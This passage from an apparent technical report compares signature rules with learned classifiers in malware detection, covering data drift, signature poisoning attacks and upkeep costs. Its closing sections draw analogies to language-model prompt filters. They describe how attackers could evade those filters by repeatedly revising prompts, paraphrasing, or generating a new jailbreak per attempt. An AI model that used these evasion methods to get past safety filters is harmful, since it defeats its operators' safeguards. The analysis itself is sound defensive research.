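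The average delays are much longer, at 237 days after a flaw's database entry and 403 days after an exploit, but they overstate how slowly the developers worked. One rule has a recorded delay of 3,401 days because it concerns a flaw from 1999. Snort already had a rule for the original attack, and the new rule followed a 2009 public demonstration of a second way to exploit the flaw.

Publicity also affects the delay. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million YARA rules from public repositories, most of them copies, and searched them for the first rule targeting each of 14 malware families. A rule for WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, appeared on the day of disclosure. The first rule took 1,236 days for Emotet and 4,589 days for QakBot. Security companies may have had private rules much earlier.

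Even good public rules spread slowly. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository was 4.2 years, and the copies don't change when the original author corrects the rule. An organisation that relies on a repository of copied rules may therefore have outdated ones even if the original authors keep theirs current.

### Classifiers tested in the right order

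For years, published tests made learned malware detectors look better than they were. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed why, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. DREBIN gives a weight to each of many app features, such as requested permissions, and MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

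In cross-validation on a mix of apps from 2014 to 2016, the malware classifiers DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Cross-validation had let them train on malware related to the test samples, including families that would not yet have existed when a real detector was trained.

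Another common error is to take malware and legitimate apps from different periods. A classifier can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, as Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam filter did with email headers. DREBIN scored 0.77 in a test with this error.

To summarise how well a detector lasts, Pendlebury and colleagues define the area under time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are the F1 scores in N successive months, then

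AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.65. Over the two test years, a neural network using the same features as DREBIN had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN. DREBIN did better for the first few months, but the more elaborate model lasted longer, contrary to Hand's rule of thumb that simpler is better when the future is unknown.

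The extended *TESSERACT* study (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) found drift less pronounced in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. Harang and Ducau (2018), in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, also found modest drift in Windows files. They trained a neural network on one month at a time from a set of three million files from 2017, then counted how many files in later months it classed as unfamiliar. They estimate that unfamiliar files replace about 1% of established ones each quarter, and that about 4% of the most recognisable files disappear, with large error bars on both.

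Harang and Ducau also found that a classifier can recognise malware before anyone has labelled an example of it. Before training on any WannaCry samples, their network was highly confident about 56% of them, and it classified 99.98% of those high-confidence samples as malicious. *EMBER2024* (2025) reports a broader test on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from training, mixed with 303,000 harmless files. A classifier's average precision (a measure for which 1 is perfect) was 0.90. On another set of malware, chosen to be hard to detect, its average precision was 0.57, although its AUROC was 0.95.

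When a classifier does decay, its features may still be useful. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose 20,000 features from Android apps in early 2015 and kept them until the end of 2021. A neural network retrained every month on this fixed list did as well as one that could also add new features, even though only about 2,100 of the original features still occurred in any recent app. Without retraining, performance fell steadily. As in the tests of hidden-state probes, the features stayed informative after the weights went out of date. This supports the usual argument against fitted weights, but also shows that old features can keep working for years if somebody updates the weights.

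### Rules and classifiers on the same malware

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*. They collected about 2,700 YARA rules from public repositories and trained two classifiers, mostly on Windows programs from January 2022. They tested both the rules and the classifiers on held-out programs from the same collection and on programs from April 2022.

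The rules caught 23% of the malware in the first test and 34% in the second, and falsely flagged just under 1% of harmless programs in both. At a similar false alarm rate, the classifiers lost some performance by April but still caught far more malware than the rules did. The rules were therefore more robust only if robustness means a smaller drop in performance rather than better detection on the new data.

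The rise to 34% may have happened because the April malware included more of what the rules covered, so it doesn't show that the rules improved with age. Ponte and colleagues also don't say that all the rules were older than the malware, so the rule writers may have seen some of the April attacks.

Combining rules with a trained classifier worked better than using either alone in some tests. When the rules ran first, a classifier trained only on the files they had missed could match or exceed one trained on all the files. The combination also resisted an attack that adds pieces of legitimate programs to malware, because the added content can fool a classifier but doesn't remove the bytes that a rule matches. Ponte and colleagues tested no other kind of attack, and one that re-encodes those bytes would be harder for the rules to detect.

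*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) followed 15 detector variants with fixed settings on malicious packages from NPM, a public library of JavaScript code. Some held up much better over time than others. The learned detectors got worse between 2022 and 2023, although the malware of that period was simpler and less disguised, so deliberate evasion doesn't explain the decline. The study concludes that robustness over time "follows the origin of a detector's decision boundary, not its paradigm", meaning that where the dividing line between good and bad came from matters more than whether the detector is rule-based or learned.

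The best recent result for an unlearned malware detector is in *Moirae* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that judge an Android app from its behaviour while it runs, without training for the task. *Moirae* compared the system with classifiers trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. From 2017 to 2021, one classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while the system's stayed between about 87% and 92%.

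This is a large advantage, but the lack of fitted weights may not be the cause. The agents saw each app's behaviour, which may change less than its code. The AI models behind them may also have learned about later malware from text published after 2016. Moirae caught only about 77% of malicious apps in 2021, partly because some do nothing harmful while being observed.

### Signatures learned from an adversary's examples

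Software can write signatures too. Polygraph was designed to stop worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. Its simplest version collects samples of a worm's traffic, uses the byte strings found in all of them as an unweighted signature, and blocks any traffic that contains every one of those strings.

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that a worm's author can mislead this system even if every sample has the correct label. The author prepares α useless strings and includes each one in each copy of the worm with probability p. A useless string appears in all of the first s samples with probability pˢ, so the signature will contain about αpˢ useless strings. A new copy escapes if it lacks any of them. The share of new copies that escape is therefore about

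1 − p^(αpˢ).

With 400 useless strings and p = 0.995, a signature built from 100 samples contains about 242 useless strings and misses 70% of new copies. With 500 samples, about 33 remain and the signature misses 15%. More samples eventually solve the problem, but the worm keeps spreading while the system collects them. In one scenario that favored the defenders, Polygraph could stop an ordinary worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers. This kind of attack raised the figure to 33%.

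The misled signature is unlearned under this report's definition, but it relies on cues that don't last, which is the usual objection to trained classifiers. Newsome and colleagues describe a second attack that puts strings typical of normal traffic into the worm, so that the system can't distinguish the worm from normal traffic without many errors. They explain how both attacks also apply to spam filters based on word probabilities.

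To take over a server, a worm must send the bytes that trigger a flaw in the server's software. The flaw determines those bytes, so the worm's author can't change them. An analyst who understands the flaw can write a signature for those bytes and ignore the rest of what the worm sends.

Hand-written rules don't necessarily generalise, though. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, had 60 students and security professionals write intrusion rules for four scenarios. The participants produced 3,146 valid rules but struggled to make them work beyond the tests they were given, and experience made little difference. The researchers conclude that people who write rules also need enough labelled data.

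### What upkeep costs

To add a signature, an analyst studies a new sample, writes a pattern, tests it and sends it to users, as *FDM* (2026) describes. One sample can be enough. The new signature can cause false alarms only on files that contain its pattern, so its effects are fairly easy to check. Even so, about a quarter of the rules that Vermeer and colleagues' company tested never went into use.

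Retraining a classifier requires labels for both malicious and harmless files, and these often arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus products take about a year to settle on whether a file is malicious. A company's own experts can label files, but by one estimate an average company can label only about 80 a day. The usual compromise is to label only the files the classifier is least certain about. The table shows the AUT over two years when the researchers retrained each month with different numbers of labels.

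| Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

At 80 files a day, the 709 labels take about nine days and give DREBIN more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling every file would take 900 days, longer than the test.

Retraining can also change the classifier's decision about any file, including those it used to classify correctly. If retraining changes the decision on 0.1% of a million legitimate programs, somebody has to check 1,000 programs before release. A new signature usually affects far fewer programs.

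Signatures take more work when there are many variants. Vermeer and colleagues found that a single network sensor could run more than 65,000 rules. Generating rules automatically reduces the work of writing them but doesn't eliminate maintenance. *AutoPYara* (2026) notes that dividing malware into more groups creates more rules to maintain, while very large groups can produce oversimplified rules that cause both false alarms and missed malware. A signature is therefore usually less work for a single new attack, but a classifier can be less work when thousands of variants share features that it already uses.

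### From bytes to meaning

Packing malware, like paraphrasing a prompt, changes the form and keeps the effect. A detector that depends on the form can fail against either, whether or not it has fitted weights. *Trident* (2026) reports that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm. Anyone with access to a prompt filter could revise prompts in the same way.

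Signatures work best when they match the bytes an exploit must contain to trigger a particular flaw. The analogy is weakest here, because no word or phrase has to appear in every version of a harmful request. The nearest equivalent is the request's purpose, and PromptSleuth's results showed that how well a filter identifies purpose depends heavily on its language model.

Text has no exact equivalent of emulation. If packed malware decodes itself in an emulator, it produces the original code, because the computer's instructions determine each step. A language model's interpretation of a paraphrase may be wrong or change with the wording. Methods that compare meanings can therefore make errors that a byte scanner doesn't.

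Malware often spreads in identical or closely related copies, so one signature can block thousands of them. But someone attacking a chatbot can have a language model write a new prompt for each attempt, so a stored prompt may never match again. Signatures are more useful against jailbreaks that people share and reuse.

If an operator replaces the language model, the hidden states change and a probe trained on them needs retraining, even if the attacks stay the same. The malware studies don't cover this source of change. A regular expression that reads the prompt gives the same result with either model.
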